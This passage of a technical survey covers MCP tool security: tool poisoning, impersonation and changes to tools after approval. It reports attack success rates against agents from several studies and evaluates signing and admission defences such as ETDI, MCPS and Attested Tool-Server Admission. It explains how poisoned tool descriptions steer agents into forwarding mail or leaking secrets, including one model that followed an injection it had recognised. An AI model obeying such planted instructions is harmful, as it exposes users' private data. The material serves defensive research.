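For the email assistant, t could be the currency tool the user approved, and δ a new sentence in its description about forwarding mail. The signature on t does not cover the changed tool t′, so t′ fails the requirement. But MCP's tool definitions have no signature field, so an honest tool on an ordinary server would fail it too.

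The requirement for the connection is simpler:

∀m: Received(m) ⇒ Sent(m)

Sent(m) means that an authenticated partner sent message m and that nobody altered it on the way. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone between the host and the server reads or changes the traffic:

Sent(m) ∧ (Leaked(m) ∨ (Received(m′) ∧ m′ ≠ m))

If the host asks for the value of 4,200 kroner and the server receives a request about 42,000, the server has received a message that no authenticated partner sent. An eavesdropper who changes nothing also satisfies this formula but doesn't violate the requirement above it, which covers only tampering and forgery. Covering secrecy would require a second clause.

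Yang and colleagues then ran 17 kinds of attack, 15 times each, on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and on the code editor Cursor. The man-in-the-middle attack worked every time on all three because the connections had neither encryption nor authentication, so this result doesn't show whether the attack would work against TLS. The change-after-approval attack worked in 14 of 15 trials on both Claude Desktop and Cursor, and in 11 of 15 on OpenAI's platform. Two add-on defences each reduced its success rate to zero on Claude Desktop. On OpenAI's platform, it succeeded slightly more often with either defence than without, but with so few trials the difference could easily be chance.

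### Tool annotations

A tool definition can include annotations, which are optional hints about the tool's behaviour. There are four besides a display title.

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation window |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes | Show a warning first |
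| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Treat its output as suspect |

The server fills in these hints itself, so it can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. A host that relied on that hint might run the tool without asking the user. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.

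That rule was a compromise. According to a March post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The final text lets each host decide how much weight to give an annotation, based on what it knows about the server. In practice, most hosts treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

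Even a truthful annotation does not prevent tool poisoning. The currency converter in the email assistant can be correctly annotated as read-only, because its description leads the model to call `send_mail` instead. A warning on `send_mail`, which comes from the host's own mail tools, does help. Annotations can also carry attack instructions, which succeeded in 24.3% of cases when Shaikh and Montaruli tested them.

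Each hint also describes only one tool, while the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The post refers to software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three once it can read and send mail. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed annotations for trust and sensitivity, which could help a host detect such combinations and require approval. The proposal was still a draft in spring 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The March post recommends network controls or sandboxing where a user needs a guarantee.

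### The official registry

The official MCP Registry opened in September 2025 with the backing of Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the server directory PulseMCP. It catalogues information about servers, while their code stays on package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, or runs on the publisher's own machines. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* still described the registry as a preview whose data the maintainers might reset.

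1. The publisher writes a file, `server.json`, with the server's name, where to find it and how to run it. The name starts with a reversed internet address, as in `io.github.alice/currency` or `com.example/currency`.
2. The publisher proves control of the namespace, which is the part before the slash. For the first name, Alice signs in to her GitHub account. For the second, the owner of example.com places a proof in the domain's DNS records or on its website.
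3. If the entry points to a package, the registry looks inside the package for an ownership marker containing the server's name. On npm this is a field called `mcpName`. Only someone who can publish the package can add the marker, so Alice cannot list Bob's package as hers.
4. The registry stores the entry under a version number. The publisher cannot edit that version's metadata afterwards and has to publish a new version to correct it.
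5. Marketplaces copy new entries, perhaps once an hour, and can add ratings or checks of their own. Hosts are supposed to get their entries from these marketplaces or from private registries, and not from the official one.

A verified namespace stops attackers from publishing under a company's domain or a developer's GitHub name unless they control that domain or account. This blocks the most direct form of tool impersonation, but not lookalikes, such as a domain with one letter changed, or attackers who have stolen the developer's account. It also doesn't stop the attack in ToolHijacker, which works just as well under the attacker's real name.

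The registry leaves code scanning to the package registries and marketplaces, and its maintainers remove malicious servers by hand once they learn of them. Version metadata is fixed, but tool definitions can still change because they come from the running server. For a remote server, the entry contains a web address, and the operator can change what runs there without editing the entry.

Whoever chooses the tool also needs to see the namespace. In the MCPSecBench tests, a malicious tool with nearly the same name as a harmless one succeeded in every trial on all three hosts. If a host gives the model only short tool names, the model can't see the namespace that the registry verified.

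### Two stricter deployments

Stacklok's ToolHive checks where a server's code came from. It runs each server in a container, an isolated environment with limited permissions, created from a stored image of the program. It checks the image using Sigstore, an open-source signing system that issues short-lived certificates tied to an existing identity, such as a GitHub account, and records each signature in a public log that nobody can rewrite. When a user starts a server from ToolHive's own registry, ToolHive computes the image's hash and uses it to look up the signatures and build records. It verifies the signatures, then compares the build record with the details listed in its registry. For example, the image for GitHub's MCP server must have been built on GitHub's machines from the official repository with one particular build script.

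Stacklok's *From unknown to verified*, published in June 2025 and last modified in January 2026, lists three settings for ToolHive's check: skip it, warn the user if it fails, or refuse to start the server if it fails. ToolHive warns by default, so a user who ignores the warning gets no protection from the check.

With the strict setting, the check catches an image replaced after the build, or one an attacker built elsewhere and published as the original. It accepts a poisoned description in the official repository, because the expected script will build and sign that version too. The container would stop a local currency server from copying a mailbox it hasn't been given access to, but the server's description could still lead the model to use the mail tools.

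Microsoft announced broader requirements for MCP servers on Windows in May 2025. A server in the Windows MCP registry would need to have signed code and a package identity, declare the privileges it needs, undergo security testing and keep its tool definitions unchanged while running. A proxy in the operating system would carry traffic between hosts and servers, and could enforce policies, obtain the user's consent and keep a record. In November 2025 Microsoft opened a public preview that included a registry on the user's device.

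Code signing on Windows gives much the same assurance as ToolHive's check. The rule that definitions must stay fixed goes further because it addresses changes after approval. The proxy can block calls, but it still needs some way to tell whether the user wanted a particular email, and a signature on the currency server doesn't help with that. Attested Tool-Server Admission, a proposal to vet servers before an agent uses them, has the same limit.

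### How often poisoned definitions work

The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025 and demonstrated the attack on Claude Desktop and Cursor. In one demonstration, it connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool looked harmless when the user approved it. The server later changed the tool's definition, adding instructions that made the agent use the legitimate server to send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker. The attack did not require a flaw in WhatsApp or the legitimate server.

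*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) measured how often such instructions work, using more than 1,300 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. Each test case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool placed beside the real ones. An attack succeeded if the model proposed the harmful call using one of the server's legitimate tools. Across 20 model configurations, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

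The most effective pattern kept the user's intended call but changed one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. It succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average, compared with 26.7% for an instruction to make a separate harmful call before some routine operation. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call still matches the user's request.

The wording of a malicious tool definition also affects whether the attack succeeds. Attack texts written for tool results succeeded only 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8B when moved into tool definitions, compared with 41.8% for the study's own texts. A tool result is the newest text in the context, while a definition sits among many others and may be irrelevant when the model reads it. Effective definitions therefore stated when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it.

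The models in MCPTox are now old, and the benchmark does not execute the calls they propose. In tests from 22 to 24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli used newer models and executed the calls. They combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building hosts, and the twelfth called the models without a framework.

The researchers assumed an attacker who controls a server that the user has installed. The attacker can alter that server's definitions and results, but not the user's messages, the framework or the model. In each test, the agent had access to a malicious server with poisoned definitions and a legitimate server with file and web tools. The researchers planted a secret in the workspace and ran a web server, standing in for the attacker's, that recorded every request it received.

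Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid tests (22.9%), counting any harmful call the agent sent, including calls that only read the secret file. The researchers' web server received a request in 742 tests, and the request contained the secret in 255 of them (2.8% of all valid tests). The 2.8% figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 tests the agent called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but never contacted the web server. A real attacker would have programmed that tool to keep whatever the agent passed to it.

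Models differed far more than frameworks did. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
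| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. The newer results don't fit that pattern. Anthropic's three newest models in the study all stayed below 2%, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor's 21.6%. Shaikh and Montaruli think the provider's investment in alignment (training a model to behave as intended) explains more than the model's size or age.

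But a low rate can have other causes. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, and Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its tasks without an attack. A model that often fails to carry out a sequence of calls would look resistant in their test. This explanation is less likely for Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the instruction as a prompt injection but still followed it.

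The attacks were also fixed in advance and based on published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data. The 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 is therefore evidence about known attacks and does not set an upper limit for an adaptive attacker.

None of the frameworks checked the content of tool definitions. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios. In five of the other set-ups, the researchers' own test code resolved such clashes by keeping the malicious definition. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, but only because it rarely completed the outgoing calls the model proposed. The rate was 34.4% in smolagents, where the model calls tools by writing code.

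Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that flags suspicious phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of these false alarms came from descriptions that rightly directed the model to another tool. Such references are useful to a model with many similar tools, so a stricter scanner would make legitimate servers harder to use. The scanner missed attacks that were placed in tool results, written in other languages or presented as company policy.

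The researchers sent five reports, including the one to the MCP maintainers, to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain's maintainers answered that their library should pass on information exactly as the server provides it. Microsoft replied that the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, describes MCP servers as trusted. Both answers place the tool server in the trusted base and leave users to decide which servers belong there. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, took the same position but agreed to clarify it in its documentation.

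## ETDI: signing tool definitions and asking again when they change

MCP does not require a host to notice when a tool's definition changes after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) proposes an extension to the protocol, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that would require this. The publisher of a tool signs its definition and gives it a version number. The host checks the signature, remembers what the user approved, and asks for approval again if the definition changes.

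### The attacks and the trusted parties

ETDI addresses tool impersonation and changes made to a tool after the user approves it. In its example of impersonation, an attacker gives a malicious tool the name, description and input schema of a document scanner and claims that a reputable company, TrustedSoft Inc., made it. The host may show the user two identical entries, or merge them and keep whichever it found first. If the user or the model picks the malicious tool, it uploads every document it checks and reports that it found nothing sensitive.

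Bhatt and colleagues call this attack "tool poisoning", but most other papers use that term for hiding instructions to the model in a tool definition. The claim that ETDI prevents tool poisoning is therefore easy to misread as covering hidden instructions, which ETDI does not check for.

The attacker can run tool servers, copy any public text, and alter a tool after the user has approved it. The attacker may also be the tool's publisher. ETDI therefore assumes that publishers guard their signing keys, but not that they leave their tools unchanged. It also depends on a trusted way to deliver public keys to the host, such as a list that ships with the software, a key registry or certificate authorities. The client, the part of the host that communicates with tool servers, must carry out the checks correctly, and the user must judge each request for approval.

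### What the client does

The publisher signs the whole definition, including the name, description, schemas, version number and the permissions the tool needs. When the client receives a new or updated definition, it follows these steps.

1. It verifies the signature with the public key of the publisher named in the definition, and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks for a record of an earlier approval under the tool's identifier. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
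3. If there is a record, it compares version numbers. For a higher number, it asks the user to approve the new version.
4. For the same number, it hashes the content and compares the result with the stored hash. A difference means that the content changed while the version number didn't, so the client logs possible tampering and asks the user again.
5. For a lower number, it logs a warning and applies a local policy, which may allow the old version, warn the user or block the tool.
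6. If the tool passes, the client stores the identifier, version, content hash and permissions for next time.

If the policy allows old versions, a publisher could exploit the step for lower version numbers by signing a malicious definition and numbering it 0.9, which the client would store without asking the user. The stored record also omits the publisher's key. Unless something else ties identifiers to publishers, anyone with a valid publisher key could offer "version 1.1" of another publisher's tool, and it would look to the user like an ordinary update.

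### Daily Wallpaper

Bhatt and colleagues use a tool called Daily Wallpaper to illustrate how a tool can change after a user approves it. Version 1.0 downloads a picture and sets it as the desktop background. It requests permission to use the internet and change the wallpaper, and the user agrees. Weeks later, the publisher, or someone who has taken over the server, changes the tool so that it searches the user's Documents folder for financial terms and uploads the files it finds, but leaves the version number at 1.0.

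Whether ETDI catches a change like this depends on where the change appears.

| Change to Daily Wallpaper | What the client finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder on the server edits the description but lacks the signing key | The signature does not match | The client rejects the tool |
| The publisher adds permission to read files and signs the definition as version 1.1 | A higher version number | The client asks the user |
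| The publisher edits the description, signs it and keeps the number 1.0 | A different hash for the same version | The client logs tampering and asks the user |
| The publisher signs a new definition as version 0.9 | A lower version number | Local policy decides |
| The publisher or an intruder changes only the server's code | The same signature, version and hash as before | The tool runs without a new request |

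The last row is the attack in Bhatt and colleagues' own example. They describe changeable server code as the fundamental issue, but their algorithm examines only the tool's definition, so it misses this attack. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP defences, uses a similar case to show the limits of approval. The malicious tool passes every check on its static description and changes its behaviour later. Only a defence that monitors the tool while it runs can observe the change.

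ETDI partly addresses this problem by letting a definition include a hash of the backend's interface specification, a file that lists the requests a web service accepts and the responses it gives. If the publisher changes the interface, the hash changes too, so the definition needs a new version and a new approval. But the wallpaper tool can start uploading files without changing the requests it accepts or the responses it gives. A dishonest publisher could also leave the old hash in place, because the client's algorithm doesn't fetch the specification to check the hash.

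### OAuth scopes and the policy engine

A fuller version of ETDI uses OAuth. An identity provider (a service that vouches for accounts) issues a signed token for each tool. The token lists the tool, its version and its scopes (the permissions it may use). The client accepts tokens only from identity providers it trusts. This makes it easier to withdraw a compromised tool's credentials and shifts trust from many publishers' keys to a few identity providers.

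Scopes constrain only services that check the token. If the wallpaper tool tried to fetch the user's files from an online storage service, that service could reject the request because the token has no scope for reading files. But a local process opens the Documents folder through the operating system, which never receives the token.

Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine that permits or denies each call based on the tool's identity, the action, the resource and the context, such as the user's department or the time of day. A policy might let Daily Wallpaper change the desktop background and do nothing else. This part of ETDI could stop the attack in the example if every file access went through the engine. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to certify or audit the components to ensure this. They allow either the host or the tool server to consult the engine,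 but if the attacker runs the server, only the host's check offers any protection.

The engine can also enforce rules about sequences of calls, such as that `convert_currency` must never call `send_mail`. A poisoned description can bypass this rule because the model proposes the `send_mail` call, and the currency tool doesn't need to run. A policy on who may receive mail would be more likely to stop the attack.

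Bhatt and colleagues offer a modified version of MCP's Python development kit as evidence, which shows that the design is feasible. They did not attack it or measure how often it stops attacks. They list the delay from remote policy checks and the burden of repeated approvals as drawbacks, but give no figures for either.

### How often impersonation works

More than a year later, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured the impersonation attack that ETDI describes. They connected an agent to one legitimate server and one malicious server. The attacker controlled the text of the malicious tool's definition, but not the host, the model, the legitimate server or the network.

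The legitimate tool, `data_fetch_and_store`, fetched a dataset and saved it. The researchers varied the malicious tool's name, description and input schema. For each combination, they ran ten differently worded requests five times each. Half the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. The table shows how often each model called the malicious tool in some of these tests. A "compatible" schema accepts the arguments the task needs.

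| Name | Description | Schema | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Unrelated | Incompatible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Copied | Copied | Incompatible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied | Copied | Compatible | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated | Copied | Compatible | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated | Copied, plus claims of official approval | Compatible | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |

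With all three parts copied or compatible, the models had little or nothing in the definitions to tell the tools apart, and a random choice would pick the malicious one about half the time. The 100% rates suggest that something else favoured the attacker's tool, perhaps its position in the list. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user for clarification in 94% of trials. Asking is safer than guessing, but it relies on the user knowing which tool is legitimate.

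The attack in the bottom row is harder for a defence based on names to stop, because the malicious tool had an unrelated name and its description merely claimed official approval. When the researchers repeated this test with five different unrelated names, DeepSeek V3 chose the malicious tool in 69.6% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 24.8%.

Anbiaee and colleagues express the underlying problem as a missing attribute. A model sees a tool t as

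attr(t) = {n(t), d(t), σ(t), m(t)}

where n is the name, d the description, σ the schema and m any other metadata. They argue that a secure system needs to add p(t), the verified identity of the provider. An ETDI signature can supply p(t), and it stops an attacker from signing as TrustedSoft Inc. without the company's key. But an attacker with a valid key of their own can sign a copied definition under their own name, and the signature check will pass. The host then has to use the publisher's identity, for instance by accepting tools from only a few chosen publishers or by sending the call to the provider the user meant. ETDI's algorithm does neither, so the user would have to spot the unfamiliar publisher in the approval window.

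### Instructions signed by their own author

Suppose the publisher of the currency server adds an instruction about forwarding mail to the description of `convert_currency` and signs the tool definition as version 1.0. The signature is valid and no earlier version exists, so the client asks the user to approve the tool. If the user agrees, the client stores the hash of the poisoned definition and protects that text against later changes.

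Approval is the only step that could catch the instruction, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them. The definition a user sees at approval can also differ from the one the model receives, as Rashidi (2026) found in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*.

The tool's code offers another way to check the description. A currency converter contains no code for forwarding mail, so an instruction to forward mail doesn't belong in its description. Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, turned this idea into an automatic test in November. They represent a tool as

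T = (n, D, C, H)

where n is the name, D the description, C the main code and H any helper functions that the code calls. The detector is a function f(T) → {benign, injected}. A language model summarises what C and H do, then compares the summary with D. The detector returns "benign" if the description accurately reflects the code and adds nothing, and "injected" if the description contains an action or requirement that the code does not support.

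The attacker in this threat model can write anything in the tool's description but cannot change the code, which the researchers assume is harmless. The attacker also has no access to the agent's model weights or standing instructions. The defender can read the source code before the agent uses the tool.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 377 poisoned tools and 126 benign ones, using small open models. The best model, Qwen3-14B, classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. They counted 16 poisoned tools that it missed and 15 benign ones that it wrongly flagged, but their results table gives slightly different error rates of 3.5% for missed attacks and 12.7% for false alarms.

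Three quarters of the tools were poisoned, so a detector that flagged everything would have been about 75% accurate. Qwen3-8B came close to doing that when given only the descriptions, flagging every attack but also 91.3% of the benign tools. When it could compare the descriptions with the code, it flagged 9.5% of the benign tools and missed 7.4% of the attacks. Access to the code helped, although the prompts also differed between the two tests.

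Fourteen of the 15 false alarms came from descriptions that overstated what the simplified benchmark code did. Exaggerated descriptions are common in real software too. The method may also flag legitimate descriptions that include an instruction to use another tool first. Such descriptions caused false alarms in Shaikh and Montaruli's phrase scanner. In a marketplace with few malicious tools, most of the tools it flags would be benign.

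The test attacks came from existing collections, and none was tailored to the detector. In two cases the injected text still stopped the checking model from returning a valid answer. Song and colleagues note that an attacker could plant misleading comments in the code, which their threat model excludes. A tool that openly describes harmful behaviour would also pass, because its description matches its code.

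This check could complement ETDI. A registry or host could compare a tool's definition with its code, and the signature and hash would show whether the definition had changed since. For a remote server, the host would also need evidence that the server runs the same code, which an ETDI signature does not provide.

### Valid calls whose meaning changes before they run

A non-malicious tool can also do something the user did not approve if its software changes after the model reads its definition and before the call runs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. When a call to `create_repository` supplies only a name, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. Suppose the model reads the definition from version 1.4 and correctly leaves out the `private` argument. While the call waits for approval,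 the operator rolls the server back to version 1.3. The approved call then creates a public repository, even though the call is unchanged and valid in both versions.

Comparing definitions doesn't always reveal such a change. Two releases of a reference server for Git, the version-control program, had the same definition for the relevant tool. Given a certain argument, the older release treated it as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the call. ETDI's content hash could be the same for both releases.

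Kim and Kang published their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, in September 2026. It links each call to the implementation whose definition the model had in context when it formed the call. Their threat model assumes an attacker who controls deployment and can choose which copies of a server are available, where calls go and when connections restart. This attacker cannot forge credentials, alter the registry of approved releases or bypass the final check before a call takes effect. The release that receives the call need not be malicious.

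For each call i, the host records the original implementation eₛ. It may also record one replacement, in a set Sᵢ that is otherwise empty. Together these form the set of implementations that may run the call:

Aᵢ⁰ = {eₛ} ∪ Sᵢ

If Aᵢ(t) is the part of this set that remains authorised at time t, the design must satisfy two conditions:

t₂ ≥ t₁ ⇒ Aᵢ(t₂) ⊆ Aᵢ(t₁) ⊆ Aᵢ⁰

effect(i, e, t) ⇒ e ∈ Aᵢ(t)

Implementations can be removed from the set but never added, and only an implementation in the set may produce the call's effect. The replacement can run only after the original has fully retired, meaning that it has no unfinished calls and no calls with an unknown outcome. Any other replacement the operator approves later applies only to new calls.

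The host may record a replacement after a human reviewer approves it, or after an automatic check of what it would do with this particular call. For a replacement e, the automatic check concerns the relation

Actual(e, i) ⊆ Summary(e, i) ⊆ Cᵢ

Cᵢ contains the effects the host permits for the call, such as creating one private repository. The summary is an upper estimate of the call's effects. Software derives it from the source code using a profile, which describes how one part of a tool's code behaves. People write and review the profile. The system verifies that the summary fits within Cᵢ but assumes that the actual effects fit within the summary, so a mistake in the profile could let a harmful call through.

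Kim and Kang tested six calls that the model had formed under GitHub version 1.4, after that version was retired and only version 1.3 remained. Three explicitly asked for a private repository and three left the setting out. A policy that allowed only the original version safely stopped all six, but the host then had to create and approve every call again. A policy that let all pending calls move to version 1.3 completed them, but three produced public repositories. Formation-consistent dispatch completed the three explicit calls and blocked the other three.

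These tests are small, but the main obstacle to wider use is the work of writing profiles. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles worked without changes on 29 of them. In the other three, the developers had reorganised the code, so the system referred the release to a human. Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often profiles would work in general.

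On a single machine, the checks added less than a millisecond. On a system spread across three machines, they added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when calls ran one at a time. With 32 calls at once, throughput fell to 62.7% of the unprotected system's.

ETDI ties the user's approval to a specific tool definition, while formation-consistent dispatch ties a call to the code that gives it meaning. The additional protection requires a much larger trusted base, including the registry, the people who register releases and write profiles, and the component that makes the final check. In the Daily Wallpaper example, the attacker may run the server and so control that component. Formation-consistent dispatch would then offer little protection, because under its threat model the attacker cannot control the final check.

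### The MCPS draft

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) combines signed tool definitions with signatures on every message between a host and a tool server. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), revised on 21 August 2026. Each party has an "agent passport", a signed document that ties its key to a web address. A trust authority issues the passports, and any organisation can set one up.

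The draft defines trust levels from 0 to 4. A party that signs its own passport always stays at level 0, which means no verification. Level 3 requires a valid signature on every tool definition, and the authority must have verified that the passport's holder controls the address. Level 4 adds a security audit and live checks for withdrawn passports.

Like ETDI, MCPS stores a hash of each tool definition. It has no version numbers for tools, so any change to the hashed text triggers the same response. By default, the client alerts the user at levels 1 and 2 and rejects the changed tool at levels 3 and 4. At the higher levels, the client would therefore reject a tool whose publisher had corrected a spelling mistake in its description, just as it would reject one that an attacker had changed.

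The client stores each hash under both the server's address and the tool's name, so a different server cannot pass its tool off as an update. MCPS also specifies how to turn a definition into bytes before hashing it. Otherwise, two programs could write the same number as 1 and 1.0, produce different hashes and raise a false alarm. ETDI's pseudo-code does not specify this conversion.

Sharif describes the hash as covering the full tool object, but the signing procedure includes only the name, description, input schema and author's address. A server could therefore change a tool's annotations without changing the hash. The August revision also negotiates its security settings during MCP's opening handshake, which the protocol had dropped a month earlier. Anyone who wanted to use MCPS with the current protocol would have to move that negotiation elsewhere.

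The draft lists "tool description poisoning" among the threats it defends against, meaning tampering with a signed description. It explicitly excludes malicious tools signed by their own authors, and warns implementers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. It mentions software tests for two reference implementations but no experiments with attacks on agents.

MCPS is a draft by Sharif, not an IETF standard. The "Standards Track" label in its header is the status Sharif hopes to obtain. The IETF's document tracker listed the March version as an individual submission with no responsible area director (the IETF official who would guide it towards publication). The August revision expires on 22 February 2027 unless Sharif replaces it.

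## Attested Tool-Server Admission: deciding which servers and tools an agent may use

A signature on a tool definition identifies the signer, but the host still has to decide whether to use that signer's server, which of its tools to allow, and how sensitive the data it sends may be. MCP leaves these decisions to the host. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, count this among three weaknesses in the protocol itself, because without attestation a server can claim any permissions.

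In May 2026, Metere proposed Attested Tool-Server Admission, a gate in the host that decides which servers and tools an agent may use. Metere works at Enclawed, which makes a security-hardened agent host and already ships this gate. The company wanted its agent to use Google's tool servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without letting the model run every tool Google offers.

Before using a server, the host checks a signed document that states how sensitive the server's data may be. It then allows only the tools on the operator's approved list for that server, and logs its decisions. The extension doesn't change any MCP messages, so hosts and servers without it work as before.

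Enclawed has two editions. In the "enclaved" edition, intended for regulated organisations such as banks and hospitals, a server that fails the document check cannot connect. The open edition runs the same check but only warns, and the host may connect to the server anyway.

### The attacker and the guarantees

The attacker can get text into the model's context, for instance through an email or a tool result, and steer the model towards any server or tool. They can run a tool server with a valid certificate for a domain they own, and that server can declare any tools and any sensitivity level. They can also intercept a genuine clearance document and replay or alter it.

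Attackers cannot forge a signature without a private key that the host trusts, and they cannot change the host's list of trusted keys after startup. They also cannot share the host, because Metere assumes that one person or organisation operates each host. The design therefore does not try to protect users of a shared host from one another. The trusted base includes the host and its key list but not the model.

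Against this attacker, Metere aims for four guarantees:

- The host never admits a server that fails the document checks.
- It never sends a call to a tool that the operator has not approved for that server.
- It records every admission decision in a log that reveals tampering.
- Nobody can add a trusted key while the host is running.

The first guarantee holds only in the enclaved edition, and none of the four covers what an approved tool does.

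### The clearance document

A server publishes its clearance document at a fixed address on its own domain. The document for the email assistant's currency server might contain these fields.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | `mcp.example.currency` | Identifies the server |
| `publisher` and `version` | `example-corp`, `2.3.1` | Describe who publishes it and which release it is |
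| `clearance` | `internal` | Sets the most sensitive level of data the server may handle |
| `capabilities` | `mcp-server` | Marks the document as one about a tool server |
| `netAllowedHosts` | `rates.example` | Lists the domains that may present the document (optional) |
| `signerKeyId` | `example-corp-prod-2026` | Names the key that signed it |
| `signature` | a string of characters | Covers all the other fields |

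The signer and the host both first put the fields into the same fixed order. The signer can sign offline, so the private key never has to be on the server.

Each clearance level has a numeric rank. Metere supplies five ladders of levels, three of which appear below, and an organisation can define its own.

| Rank | Default | US government | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public | Unclassified | Public |
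| 1 | Internal | Controlled unclassified | Internal |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential | Protected health information |
| 3 | Restricted | Secret | Sensitive health information |
| 4 | Restricted-plus | Top secret | Embargoed research |
| 5 | Sensitive compartmented | Top secret, compartmented | (none) |

A server with level s meets a required level r under this condition:

s ⪰ r ⇔ rank(s) ≥ rank(r)

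If the host requires "confidential" clearance (level 2) and the currency server has only "internal" clearance (level 1), the server fails the check. The rule adapts the Bell–LaPadula model of 1973, which describes how to keep secrets from people without the clearance to see them.

The host takes r from its settings for the server, not from the data in a particular call. If the operator registers the currency server at "internal" and the model copies a line from a confidential email into the arguments of `convert_currency`, the check still passes, because nothing in the call marks that line as confidential.

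The document also has no field for the ladder that the signer used. If two organisations define their own ladders, the same word can rank differently in each, and a host could accept a server for data that the signer never meant it to handle.

### The eight rules

The host downloads the document and applies eight rules in order. In the enclaved edition, it refuses the server at the first failure.

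| | The host requires that | Attack this stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The document is well formed and lists the capability `mcp-server` | Presenting a signed document about something else, such as an Enclawed extension, which uses the same format |
| 2 | It names a signing key and has a signature | Declaring a high clearance with nobody vouching for it |
| 3 | The key is in the host's list of trusted keys | Signing the document with a key the attacker has just made |
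| 4 | The key has not expired | Using an old key, perhaps stolen after its owner stopped guarding it |
| 5 | The host lets this key approve this level | Getting a minor signer to vouch for a highly sensitive server |
| 6 | The signature matches the document | Raising the level after signing, or naming a trusted key without having it |
| 7 | The level is at least the required one | Using a genuine low-level server for more sensitive work |
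| 8 | The server's domain is in the signed list, if there is one | Copying a genuine document to the attacker's domain |

Rules 3 to 5 depend on the host's trust root, its list of trusted keys. Each entry contains a public key, the levels that key may approve and, optionally, an expiry date. In the development version, for example, the key for community signers can approve nothing above "internal", so someone who stole it could not use it to certify a server as "restricted".

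In the enclaved edition, the host loads the trust root at startup and immediately locks it against changes. A model that obeys an attacker therefore cannot add the attacker's key to the running host.

Anyone can download a clearance document, and the server presenting it never has to prove that it holds a private key. Only rule 8 ties the document to the server, by comparing the domain that TLS has confirmed with the document's signed list of domains. But the list is optional, and Metere's own sample document omits it. An attacker could copy that document to their own domain and pass all eight rules wherever the host trusts the signer, although the host would still refuse to call the server unless it was in the host's registry. For documents without a list, Metere relies on mutual TLS, in which the host and the server both present certificates, and on careful choice of trusted keys.

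The rules don't check the document's age or the server's version number. If the signer lowers a server's clearance after discovering a fault, the server can keep presenting the old document until the signing key expires. The operator could remove the key, but that would also cut off every other server whose document was signed with it. Metere lists expiry dates for documents and online revocation of keys as future work.

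### Why admission does not authorise tools

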